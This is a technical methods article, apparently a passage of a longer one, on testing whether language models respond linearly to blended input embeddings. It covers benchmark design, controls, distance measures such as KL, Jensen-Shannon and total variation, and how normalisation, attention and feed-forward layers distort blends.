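Backour built a benchmark of 1,000 items that follows most of this advice. Each item has a prompt with one slot, two component words and two answer words. For example, one item has the prompt "[slot] is hot or cold? Reply with one word.", the components "lava" and "fridge", and the answers "hot" and "cold". The items cover colour, temperature, size, speed, hardness, weight and brightness.

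| Condition | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each component word is one token | Slots that hold different numbers of vectors at the two endpoints | No phrases, few names or rare words |
| Each answer word is one token | Answers whose probability depends on several successive predictions | No evidence about longer answers |
| The trained model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.5 at each endpoint | Questions that the model can't answer, and endpoints that agree | Only easy questions with clearly different answers |
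| Every item passes for both model families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 | Differences between models that are really differences between items | Loss of any word that either tokenizer splits |
| The chat template closes the reasoning block before the answer | Probability that goes to the start of a chain of reasoning | No evidence about answers that follow written reasoning |

The third condition prevents the most serious misreading. Suppose a model gave "hot" a probability of 0.8 for lava and, wrongly, 0.7 for fridge. It would answer "hot" at every weight, and the flat curve would make lava seem to dominate the blend, even though both components led to the same answer. The condition also keeps the endpoints far apart, which is necessary for telling the arithmetic mixture from the geometric one. But pairs of near-synonyms can't meet it, so results on this benchmark are weak evidence about blends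 of similar words.

In the published examples, whenever a question names both options, the first option belongs to the first component. A model that tends to repeat the first option would therefore appear to favour the first component. Anyone who reuses the design could remove this bias by asking each question with the options in both orders. The items also share words, with "sun" and "granite" each occurring in two of the ten published examples. A thousand items therefore provide less evidence than a thousand independent items would, and error bars should come from resampling the words rather than the items.

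The benchmark measures only the relative probability of the two answer words. Marro and colleagues found that Llama 3 can output "green" as the most common colour of a blend of apples and bananas, which a comparison of "red" with "yellow" would miss. It is better to save the whole probability distribution and calculate the two-word figure from it. The prompts also omit articles, as in "whale is big or small". This is the same at both endpoints, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but more natural prompts would be a useful check.

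### The shrinking norm

The average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, unless they point in the same direction. If both have length r and the angle between them is θ, their blend has the length (or norm)

r √(1 − 2w(1−w)(1 − cos θ))

For two orthogonal vectors of length r, cos θ is 0, and an even blend has length r√0.5, or about 0.71r. A 90 to 10 blend has length of about 0.91r. An equal blend of four mutually orthogonal vectors of length r has length 0.5r.

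Real embeddings are often less than 90 degrees apart. Kawamura and colleagues compared the three most likely tokens at each masked position in four diffusion models, on two sets of problems. The cosine between these tokens' embeddings averaged 0.45 to 0.75, depending on the model and the problem set. If two such embeddings were equally long, an even blend of them would be 85 to 94 per cent as long as each one. However, candidates for the same position tend to be similar words, and the embeddings of unrelated words may be further apart.

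The mask embedding is further from ordinary tokens. In the model LLaDA, it was about 89 degrees from the average of the leading candidates, and an even blend of the two had 0.86 times the length of the mask embedding. The ratio would be about 0.71 if both vectors were equally long, but the candidates' average was longer, by a factor of about 1.4 when calculated back from the formula. The blend's direction was therefore 60 per cent of the way from the mask embedding to the candidates' average, instead of halfway. In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) measured an angle of about 73 degrees in a much smaller diffusion model. That model's token embeddings had nearly the same length for common and rare words, so a short blend is an unusual input for it.

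Normalisation removes the vector's length from each block's input but not from the residual stream, so the early layers' outputs outweigh a short blend more than they would an ordinary token. To correct this, it is reasonable to rescale the blend to the weighted average of its components' lengths, w‖x_A‖ + (1−w)‖x_B‖, which leaves the inputs at w = 0 and w = 1 unchanged. In models that add a position vector to the embedding, such as GPT-2, the rescaling should come before that addition so that it doesn't also stretch the position vector.

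The plain blend should remain the main test, because rescaling changes the property under test. A rescaled even blend of two orthogonal embeddings has weights of about 0.71 each. These don't sum to 1, so even a perfectly linear model could fail on rescaled blends. Both results are still needed. If a model fails on plain blends but comes much closer to the average on rescaled ones, the unusual length of the plain blend is probably responsible for much of the failure. If the two results agree, researchers can rule out that explanation.

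Rescaling matters most for components that are far apart and for blends of many tokens. If two embeddings have equal length and a cosine above 0.9, an even blend keeps at least 97 per cent of that length, so rescaling will hardly change it.

Both diffusion papers replace the straight line between the mask and the candidates with an arc along which the vector's length stays constant. In this method, called spherical interpolation, the weight sets what fraction of the angle the blend covers. Kawamura and colleagues compared it with a straight-line blend rescaled to the same length. The arc gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, with gains ranging from 0.6 percentage points for the model Dream to 6.1 points for LLaDA 1.5, both on the same set of programming problems.

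These gains are in problem solving and don't show that the output is closer to an average. For two token vectors of equal length, the arc and the rescaled straight line give the same blend at even weights but differ at uneven ones. When the second of two orthogonal tokens has a 30 per cent share, the straight-line blend lies 23 degrees from the first token and the arc blend lies 27 degrees from it. Because the same weight gives a different blend on the arc, the arc belongs in a separate comparison.

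### The controls

Two controls have a known correct result and mainly catch programming errors. The first is to run the endpoints through the same code as the blend. If the researcher inserts the vector for "lava", the output should match the ordinary run on "lava" up to rounding. The outputs can differ because an ordinary run starts from token numbers, while a blended run starts from vectors. For example, Gemma models multiply each embedding by a constant after looking it up, and Gemma 3n also looks up extra vectors for each token at every layer, which a blend of the input embeddings alone would miss.

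The second control is to blend a token with itself. Since w x_A + (1−w) x_A = x_A for every w, the output should not change as w varies. If it does, the weights don't sum to 1, the rescaling is wrong, or the rounding error is large enough to matter. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so it is safer to calculate the blend at higher precision and convert it afterwards.

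Blending a token with an unrelated one helps to explain why it stops affecting the answer. If "fridge" has no effect once its share of a blend with "lava" falls to 40 per cent, "lava" may have displaced it, or 40 per cent may be too small a share. A blend of 40 per cent "fridge" and 60 per cent "Tuesday" distinguishes these cases, since "Tuesday" has no obvious temperature. If the model still answers "cold", 40 per cent is enough when the other token doesn't suggest a different temperature. Several unrelated tokens are better than one, because any single token may have associations that affect the answer.

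Untrained controls, which are networks of the same design with random weights, separate the effects of the architecture from those of training. Backour used five for each trained model, and their scores were very similar, which suggests that the comparison didn't depend on the particular random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned to answer "hot" for lava, so it can't meet the condition on the endpoints. The researcher therefore has to select the items with the trained model and compare the networks by their hidden states, not by their answers.

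Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly orthogonal, so blends in an untrained network shrink to about 0.71 of the original length. Blends of trained embeddings may shrink less. Another control, which keeps the trained embedding matrix and randomises only the layers, would remove this difference.

The pairs should include some with similar predictions and some with dissimilar ones. Wu and colleagues selected only soft tokens whose two leading components led to clearly different predictions. Janiak and colleagues compared both kinds in a small Qwen2 model and found a nearly linear response for similar prompts and a sharp jump for dissimilar ones, so the conclusion of a study with only one kind could depend on which kind it used. Similar pairs also make a low error easy to achieve, so the error is informative only relative to the gap between the endpoints. For example, if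 the endpoint probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, any output between them is within 0.02 of the correct average, even if the model ignores one component.

The last control states the same uncertainty in words, such as "An object is equally likely to be lava or a fridge. Is it hot or cold?" If the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.97 here as well, its one-sided answer to the blend may have little to do with vectors, because some chat models may rarely divide their probability between two answers, however the uncertainty is presented. If the model divides its probability for this prompt but not for the blend, it can express the uncertainty, but the blend doesn't convey it. The arithmetic mixture should remain the reference, because the worded prompt changes the context and "unclear" would be a reasonable reply to it. The order of the two objects may also matter, so both orders are worth running.

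### The procedure in pseudocode

In the procedure for one slot and two components, run(v) returns the next-token distribution and the final state when vector v is in the slot, and |v| is the length of v.

```
for each item (prompt, token A, token B, unrelated token U):
    a, b, u = embeddings of A, B, U
    check that run(a) and run(b) match the ordinary runs on A and B
    skip the item if the trained model fails the endpoint condition

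    for w in 0, 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1:
        v = w*a + (1-w)*b
        target = w*|a| + (1-w)*|b|
        save run(v)                      # plain blend
        save run(v * target / |v|)       # rescaled blend
        save run(w*a + (1-w)*a)          # token with itself
        save run(w*a + (1-w)*u)          # A with unrelated token
        save run(w*u + (1-w)*b)          # B with unrelated token

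    save the runs with the uncertainty stated in words

repeat on the selected items with several untrained networks
```

With 1,000 items and 21 weights, the plain and rescaled blends together take 42,000 runs per network, or 252,000 for a trained model and five untrained controls. The prompts are only a sentence or two long and each run predicts a single token, so the computation is modest for a small model. For a large model, a researcher could test all 21 weights on a random subset of the items and only the weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the rest.

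## How to measure the distance from the average

For each blend, we compare the model's output distribution p with m, the arithmetic mixture of the outputs from the endpoint runs, which p would equal if the model responded linearly. The two are almost never identical, so the conclusion depends on how we measure the gap. Some measures barely change when a model ignores a component, and others change a lot because of tokens that hardly matter.

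### Five distances

The KL divergence between the average m and the model's output p gives two distances, depending on the order of its arguments. KL(m ‖ p) is large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the average. KL(p ‖ m) is large when the model gives substantial probability to a token that has almost none under the average. Both are in nats if the logarithms are natural.

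Only KL(m ‖ p) responds strongly to a dropped component. In the three-token example, component A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and component B swaps the first two. If the output for an even blend equals A's, KL(m ‖ p) is 1.43 nats. Lowering both 0.01 probabilities to 0.0001 would raise it to 3.52 nats. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 1.05 nats, so there is no upper limit.

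KL(p ‖ m) rises only from 0.58 to 0.63 nats under the same change. When p equals A's distribution q_A, the average already contains a share w of it, so m(y) is at least w q_A(y) for every token. The ratio q_A(y) / m(y) is therefore never above 1/w, and

KL(q_A ‖ m) ≤ −ln w

The limit is 0.69 nats at w = 0.5 but only 0.11 nats at w = 0.9, where a model that ignored the minor component would still appear close to the average. In *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Nielsen (2019) uses the name "skew K-divergence" for this quantity, the KL divergence from a component to a mixture that contains it.

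This leniency suits some purposes. Kawamura and colleagues wanted to stop a diffusion model from filling two positions with "New Diego" when the prompt asked for either "New York" or "San Diego". They used a KL divergence whose first argument was the model's output and whose second was the probabilities the same model gives when it fills one position at a time. Suppose those probabilities are 0.495 for each city and 0.005 for each nonsensical combination. An output that always chooses "New York" scores 0.70 nats, while one that spreads probability evenly over the four combinations scores 1.61. That ranking is right for avoiding nonsense, but it doesn't show whether the model can still produce "San Diego".

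The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two:

JS(m, p) = ½ KL(m ‖ (m + p)/2) + ½ KL(p ‖ (m + p)/2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, and it stays finite when one distribution gives a token zero probability, because the midpoint still gives that token half the probability the other distribution does. Nielsen notes that the divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, reached when the distributions have no tokens in common. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its unit. The square root of the divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do.

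Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(m, p) = ½ Σ |m(y) − p(y)|

Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition. If one token is drawn from each distribution, and the draws may be coordinated in any way, total variation is the lowest achievable probability that the tokens differ. When total variation is 0.23, the two tokens can match at most 77 per cent of the time.

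The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities, which makes it more sensitive than total variation to changes in rare tokens:

H(m, p) = √(1 − Σ √(m(y) p(y)))

This version runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su use a version that is larger by a factor of √2, and note that some authors define total variation as twice the formula above.

These measures treat rare tokens differently. Suppose the average gives a token a probability of 0.01, while the model gives it one in ten billion and keeps the other tokens in the right proportions. Total variation is 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.003 nats and the Hellinger distance is 0.07, but KL(m ‖ p) is 0.17 nats. That is higher than KL(m ‖ p) for the geometric mixture in the three-token example, which moves 23 per cent of the probability to the wrong token. A large KL(m ‖ p) therefore does not by itself show that the model dropped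 a component.

The reverse mistake is less likely, because a small KL(m ‖ p) guarantees a small total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. However, KL(m ‖ p) can become infinite if a computer rounds a tiny probability in p to zero. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits, in 32-bit precision, avoids this.

### The three-token example

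The table gives the distance from the even arithmetic mixture (0.455, 0.455, 0.09) to three possible outputs. The third output, (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), puts most of its probability on a token that neither component favours. The last row gives the highest value each measure can take when the output equals one component of an even blend. The measures reach these values when the components have no tokens in common.

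| Output | KL(m ‖ p) | KL(p ‖ m) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mixture | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Component A alone | 1.43 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mostly token 3 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Limit for one component alone | none | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

All five measures rank the outputs in the same order, but the relative distances differ. The geometric mixture is about a ninth as far from the average as component A is by KL(m ‖ p), a quarter as far by Jensen–Shannon and half as far by total variation. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore describe the same output as nearly linear or as halfway to collapse.

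The limits also help in judging how large a measured distance is. For an even blend, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.17 nats is close to the 0.22 that complete collapse can produce at most, though the general maximum is 0.69. If KL(p ‖ m) for an even blend is above 0.69 nats, the output can't be either component or any weighted average of the two, so it must contain something else.

The measures should cover the whole vocabulary. If they covered only tokens 1 and 2, as in the two-answer fruit example, the even arithmetic and geometric mixtures would be identical.

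Wu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the output for a soft token with the separate outputs for its two leading components. The divergence was usually near zero for the leading component and often near the maximum for the runner-up, which they took as evidence that the leading component dominates. But one component often has nearly all the weight in a soft token. If the weights are 96 to 4 and the components' outputs share no tokens, a perfectly linear model would score 0.014 nats for the leading component and 0.61 for the runner-up. To distinguish collapse from linearity, a test also needs more even weights and a measure of the output's distance from the arithmetic mixture.

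Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced soft tokens with their leading component and compared the resulting KL divergences with the divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. On that scale, almost any two reasonable predictions look close, because with 150,000 tokens a fully confident prediction is about 12 nats from uniform. The distance between the two endpoints is a better basis for comparison.

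### Fitting a weight to the output

A single distance mixes two kinds of error. The model may have used the right components in the wrong proportions, or it may have produced something that no proportion can explain. To separate these, we can look for the weight whose arithmetic mixture comes closest to the output. Let

m_v = v q_A + (1−v) q_B

and let w* be the value of v between 0 and 1 that minimises KL(m_v ‖ p). The problem is convex, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum. The KL divergence that is left at w* is the remainder.

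When w* lies strictly between 0 and 1, the total error is exactly the sum of the two parts:

KL(m_w ‖ p) = KL(m_w ‖ m_w*) + KL(m_w* ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the error in the weight, and the second is the remainder. If the best weight is 0 or 1 and the remainder isn't zero, the two terms can add up to less than the total.

Together, w* and the remainder distinguish the outputs in the table. For component A alone, w* = 1 and the remainder is zero, so its entire distance from the average, 1.43 nats, is due to the wrong weight. For the geometric mixture, w* = 0.5 and the entire distance of 0.15 nats is remainder. The output that favours token 3 also has w* = 0.5, but its remainder is 1.80 nats.

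Plotting w* against w shows how the output changes along the blend. A linear model gives a diagonal line with no remainder. A model that collapses onto one component gives a step from 0 to 1, also with little remainder. The step need not be at 0.5; a step at 0.3 means that the output switches to component A once A has 30 per cent of the weight. A flat line at 1, with a jump only at w = 0, would mean that the output matches A at practically any share.

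An S-shaped curve is harder to interpret because averaging the logits also produces one. In the three-token example, the fitted weight for the geometric mixture is 0.72 at w = 0.6, 0.87 at w = 0.7 and 0.98 at w = 0.9. At w = 0.7 the total error is 0.16 nats, split about equally between the weight and the remainder. With the more extreme probabilities of 0.0001, the fitted weight at w = 0.7 is already 0.97, so the curve looks almost like a step even though nothing before the softmax has distorted the blend. The remainder distinguishes the two cases here because the geometric mixture gives token 3 far too much probability. If the components shared no third token, the remainder would be zero in both cases. It therefore helps to plot the geometric mixture's fitted weight next to the model's.

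If the endpoints are nearly equal, almost any weight fits, so w* is meaningless even when the remainder is tiny. Averaging the curves over many items can also make the fit unreliable, because it can hide steps. Suppose every item switches abruptly from one component to the other, at points spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average curve is then a perfect diagonal, even though no item responded linearly.

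Janiak and colleagues mention a similar effect in their averaged curves. They also calculated each curve's maximum slope before taking the median, which avoids the problem because a step is steep wherever it occurs. A linear curve from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1 throughout, while an abrupt switch on a grid with steps of 0.05 has a slope of up to 20.

### Measures on hidden states

Distances between outputs don't show where in the network a distortion arises. For that, one can compare the hidden state for the blend with the states at the endpoints after each layer. Let h(w) be the state for a blend with weight w, with h(1) for component A and h(0) for component B. Backour defines the recovered weight as

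α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. Geometrically, one draws a line from h(0) to h(1), drops a perpendicular onto it from h(w), and reads off how far along it lands. If a layer preserves the blend exactly, α(w) = w. At the blended position, this is true by construction before the first layer, which makes a useful check on the code.

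Backour condenses the curve into a score called CALIB:

CALIB = 1 − (1/Z) × average of |α(w) − w|

The constant Z sets the scale so that exact preservation scores 1 and a hard threshold at one half scores 0. Under such a threshold, α is 0 below w = 0.5 and 1 above it, so the error is w in the lower half and 1 − w in the upper half. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average error is

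∫₀^½ w dw + ∫_½¹ (1 − w) dw = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

so Z = 1/4, and CALIB is 1 minus four times the average error. A score of 0.6 therefore means that the recovered weight is off by 0.1 on average.

On a grid, the constant is slightly less than 0.25. With 21 weights in steps of 0.05, the hard threshold's errors on either side of w = 0.5 add up to 4.5. At w = 0.5 the threshold outputs either 0 or 1, which adds another 0.5, so the average error is 5/21, or about 0.238. Using 0.25 instead would give the hard threshold a score of about 0.05 rather than 0.

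The score can be negative. A model that gives component A full weight for every blend has an average error of 0.5 and a score of −1. A model that switches abruptly from one component to the other at 0.3 instead of 0.5 scores −0.16. Very different curves can have the same score, so the curves are worth publishing too.

The order of averaging matters even more. If each item has a hard threshold and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error per item is 1/3, which gives a score of −0.33. The same data would get a perfect score of 1 if the recovered weights were averaged over items before taking the error. Researchers should calculate the score for each item and then average the scores.

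The recovered weight also has a blind spot. It measures position along the line between the endpoints and ignores distance from that line. Suppose h(0) is (0, 0), h(1) is (1, 0), and the state for an even blend is (0.5, 5). The recovered weight is exactly 0.5, but the state is five times as far from the line as the endpoints are from each other. A complete report should include the part that lies off the line:

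ρ(w) = ‖h(w) − h(0) − α(w)(h(1) − h(0))‖ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖

In this example ρ is 5, while a linear response has ρ = 0. Some deviation is normal. For example, if a normalisation step rescales an even blend of two orthogonal states of equal length back to that length, α is still 0.5 but ρ becomes 0.21.

Janiak and colleagues used a different measure, the distance of the blended run's final state from one endpoint, divided by the distance between the endpoints. This includes movement in every direction, but it can't tell movement towards the other endpoint from movement away from the line. The two measures complement each other. If both start from the same endpoint, Pythagoras' theorem gives

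(relative distance)² = α² + ρ²

A recovered weight of 0.5 with a relative distance of 0.64, for example, means that ρ is 0.4.

A hidden state with α = w and ρ = 0 doesn't establish that the output equals the average of the separate outputs. If these values hold for the vectors that enter the unembedding, the output is the geometric mixture of the separate outputs, not the arithmetic one. Hidden-state measures are best for comparing layers, or a trained network with its untrained controls, but linearity has to be tested on the output.

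### Why cosine similarity needs a baseline

Shen and colleagues tested linearity with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They blended the latest tokens from three drafts and compared Llama-2-7B's output for the blend with the weighted sum of its outputs for the three tokens separately. The average cosine was at least 0.6 for the first ten new tokens, and they concluded that the model was sufficiently linear over that span.

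A cosine of 0.6 between the model's output for a blend and the average of the separate outputs doesn't rule out collapse, where the model follows one component and ignores the rest. If three components have output vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and the model follows only one of them, the cosine between its output and the equal-weight average is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With two components, it is about 0.71. Uneven weights raise the cosine further if the model follows the heaviest component.

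A shared direction makes the cosine even less informative. Hidden states in many models are anisotropic, meaning they are spread unevenly across directions. They have a large part in common, so even states for unrelated texts have a high cosine. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that random pairs had an average cosine of 0.86 for BLOOM-560M and up to 0.99 for other models, at the layers where representations of different languages were most alike.

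The effect follows from geometry. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calculated an average state for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and then the mean of these averages. In the early and middle layers, a typical token's average was about 0.8 times as far from this overall mean as the mean was from zero. At the last layer the figure was 0.3. If two tokens' averages lie at these distances from the mean, in directions at right angles to each other and to the mean itself, their cosine is 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92 at the last layer. Two unrelated tokens could therefore pass a threshold of 0.6 even in GPT-2's early layers. Shen and colleagues used a different model and gave no baseline for it.

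Logits have the same problem. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the cosine greatly. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) rank three tokens in opposite orders and have a cosine of 0.2. Adding 10 to every number raises the cosine to 0.99, while subtracting each list's mean lowers it to −1. Such offsets are likely in practice, because the output vectors of different tokens also share a direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.518 between these vectors and their mean.

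One remedy is to measure the cosine for unrelated inputs, μ, and rescale:

corrected cosine = (cosine − μ) / (1 − μ)

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of correction, with pairs of unrelated questions as the baseline. The baseline cosine μ was above 0.90 for several Qwen models. With μ = 0.90, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5 after correction. The baseline has to come from the same model and layer as the cosine being corrected.

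Another remedy is to subtract the mean state before taking cosines, but this can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared survey data with the distances between a model's states for demographic groups. Subtracting the mean raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested.

For blends, α and ρ avoid the difficulty because both use differences between states, which cancel any shared part. If a researcher still reports a cosine, the most informative baseline is the cosine between the average of the endpoint states and each endpoint alone, which is the value complete collapse would produce. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found average cosines of 0.996 and 0.998 between states for soft tokens and states for their leading component. Without the corresponding cosine for an exact average, it is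 unclear how much of that similarity comes from collapse, how much from a shared direction, and how much from soft tokens that were already nearly pure.

### A decision rule

Each blend's output should be compared with at least four references: the arithmetic mixture of the separate outputs, their geometric mixture, the output for component A alone and the output for component B alone. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a good choice of distance because it is bounded and satisfies the triangle inequality, so an output can't be within a distance t of two references that are more than 2t apart.

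One reasonable tolerance is a fifth of the distance from the arithmetic mixture to the nearer component. In the three-token example, that distance is 0.42 and the tolerance is 0.083. The two mixtures are 0.21 apart, which is more than twice the tolerance, so no output can match both. An item can't distinguish between references that are closer together than twice the tolerance. The researcher should also set aside items whose reachability floor is so high that no output could match the arithmetic mixture.

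| Reference within the tolerance | Fitted weight | Remainder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture | Close to w | Near zero | Linear response |
| Geometric mixture | Close to the geometric mixture's own | Close to the geometric mixture's own | Consistent with a linear response up to the softmax |
| One component | Close to 0 or 1 | Near zero | Collapse |
| None | Between 0 and 1, but not w | Near zero | Right components, wrong proportions |
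| None | Any | Large | Something neither component predicts |

The tolerance matters because one reference is always the closest, even when none is close. For the output that puts 0.90 on token 3, the closest of the four references is the geometric mixture, at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.19 nats. That is larger than the divergence between component A and the arithmetic mixture, so it would be wrong to call the output geometric.

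Kawamura and colleagues compared their model outputs with both mixtures and found them closer to the geometric one in all four models (for LLaDA, 0.04 nats against 0.21). They did not report the distance to any individual run, so the outputs might simply match one of the runs. With their settings and two blended positions, the run in which both positions stay masked has a weight of 0.49, so the geometric mixture could lie close to that run. Their "New Diego" test makes a match with the masked run less likely, because blended inputs scored much better than fully masked ones, but it doesn't rule out that the outputs collapsed onto one of the candidate words.

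One can judge a model by counting an item as linear if its output matches the arithmetic mixture at every weight tested between 0.3 and 0.7, then reporting the share of linear items with a 95 per cent interval. The sample size is the number of items, because the weights tested on one item aren't independent observations. If 93 per cent of 1,000 independent items pass, the interval runs from about 91 to 95 per cent. At the same pass rate with 70 items, the number of prompts in Kawamura and colleagues' comparison, it runs from about 87 to 99 per cent. If the whole interval must lie above 90 per cent, the first result would pass and the second would be undecided. Both intervals would be wider if items shared words. The quartiles that Janiak and colleagues plot show instead how much prompt pairs differ from one another.

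The fifth, the 90 per cent and the range of weights are judgement calls, and other values would be defensible. The experimenter should fix them, along with the distance measure and the set of tokens, before looking at the main results. A small pilot on separate items can show whether the references are far enough apart for the tolerance to work.

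## Which components break the property, and how to find them

A transformer contains only a few kinds of operation, and some of them preserve a blend exactly. We can therefore look for the cause of a failed test by checking the operations in order, from the embedding to the softmax.

### The steps that preserve a blend

The embedding lookup causes no error, because a blend is by definition an average of looked-up rows. Adding a position vector p is harmless too, as long as both components occupy the same position:

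w(x_A + p) + (1−w)(x_B + p) = w x_A + (1−w) x_B + p

Some models instead rotate both vectors in the blend by the same angle, and rotating their average gives the average of the rotated vectors. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a bias also preserve averages.

Addition in the residual stream preserves the averaging property, so if every block were affine, the stream would be affine at every depth. The blocks aren't affine, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* attributes this mostly to the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block and the normalisation, and less to attention. It adds that writing a state as a sum of earlier outputs doesn't show that a network is linear, because this is possible for every neural network. Without residual connections, each state is still a weighted sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

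### Normalisation

RMSNorm and LayerNorm both divide by a number that depends on the blend. This division is the only nonlinear step in either, because LayerNorm's mean subtraction is linear (*DifFRACT*, 2026).

If two components are orthogonal and equally long, the division in normalisation restores the length that their blend loses. In an even blend, it raises their shares from 0.5 each to 0.71 each. At w = 0.8, the shares become 0.97 and 0.24, instead of the 0.8 and 0.2 of a linear response. The ratio is still 4 to 1, but the recovered weight rises to 0.86, so even a single normalisation step slightly favours the majority component.

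Unequal vector lengths also distort the ratio. When A and B are run separately, normalisation gives their vectors the same length, so the average contains equal amounts of each. If A's vector is twice as long as B's, normalising an even blend of the two gives 0.89 of A and 0.45 of B.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much GPT-2 needs the division. They replaced the divisor with a fixed average value, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. Across all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing every divisor this way left the loss on held-out text only 0.01 to 0.07 nats per token higher than in models that had the same extra training but kept their normalisation. This doesn't mean that the division is unimportant in the original model, whose other parts had adapted to it. When the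 researchers removed all the steps at once, they damaged the model beyond repair.

A second experiment in the same paper, on attribution patching, is more relevant to blends. Attribution patching is a shortcut for estimating how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. It measures the slope of the output at the starting activation and extends it in a straight line, so the estimate is exact if the output changes linearly all the way from one activation to the other. On 480 prompts with varying names, places and objects, the estimates for GPT-2 Small were no better without normalisation than with it, although many researchers had expected normalisation to be the main source of error. Most of the curvature must therefore come from attention or the feed-forward blocks, at least for this model and task.

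### Attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, build their method on the fact that an attention score, the dot product of a query and a key, is bilinear: it is linear in either one if the other stays fixed. When both positions hold blends, the score expands into

w² q_A·k_A + (1−w)² q_B·k_B + w(1−w)(q_A·k_B + q_B·k_A)

A linear response would be w q_A·k_A + (1−w) q_B·k_B. In an even blend, each text's own score therefore counts for a quarter instead of a half. The remaining half of the weight falls on the cross terms, which compare a query from one text with a key from the other and never occur in an ordinary run. The linear value exceeds the actual score by

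w(1−w)(q_A − q_B)·(k_A − k_B)

which is zero if the two texts have the same query or the same key.

Correct scores would not be enough, though, because each query position has only one attention pattern, and in a blend of two texts that pattern has to serve both. Consider these two texts, with one token per word:

- A: "my aunt Sally called me last night and aunt"
- B: "we all drove to see aunt Mary and aunt"

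Kamath and colleagues traced attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that help to complete a second "Aunt" with the name that followed the first. Such a head should copy "Sally" from position 3 in text A and "Mary" from position 7 in text B. Suppose it gives the name a score of 10 and every other position a score of 0. Nearly all its attention then goes to the name in each separate run, so the average of the two outputs is half "Sally" and half "Mary".

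In the blend, position 3 mixes "Sally" with "drove", and position 7 mixes "night" with "Mary". Both texts end in "and aunt", so we can assume they share the query. At w = 0.5, each position then has a score of 5 and receives 49 per cent of the attention.

| What the head copies | "Sally" | "Mary" | "drove" | "night" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear response, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend, w = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
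| Linear response, w = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend, w = 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

In the even blend, half of what the head copies is irrelevant. At w = 0.7 the scores are 7 and 3, which the attention softmax converts to weights of 98 and 2 per cent. "Mary" almost disappears, even though text B makes up 30 per cent of the blend. "Drove" is also from text B, but it keeps nearly its full 30 per cent because it is at the position the head attends to for text A.

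If the queries also differed and the cross terms were zero, the scores in the even blend would be only 2.5, and about 22 per cent of the attention would go to the seven positions unrelated to either name.

The property holds much better with a single blended slot. In "Are ★ red?", the other positions hold ordinary tokens, and a head that reads from the slot gets relevant content for either fruit. In the first layer, the query at "?" is the same for both fruits, so its attention score for the slot is linear in w. If the slot also receives the same share of attention in both separate runs, the head's output is exactly the average.

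If the attention shares differ, some error remains. Suppose the head gives the slot 0.9 of its attention when the slot holds "apples" and 0.1 when it holds "bananas". Averaged over the two separate runs, the head copies 0.45 of the apples vector and 0.05 of the bananas vector. In the even blend, the scores average to give an attention share of 0.5, so the head copies 0.25 of each vector. From the second layer onwards, the positions after the slot also contain information from the blend, so their queries and keys both vary with w and the cross terms return. These cross terms should be smaller than in a blend of whole texts, because those positions still share everything that comes from the ordinary context.

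### Feed-forward blocks

ReLU, the simplest of the nonlinear functions used in feed-forward blocks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a neuron's input is +2 for component A and −2 for component B. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1, but an even blend gives it an input of 0 and therefore an output of 0. With a weight of w = 0.8 on A, the input and output are both 1.2, while the weighted average of the separate outputs is 1.6.

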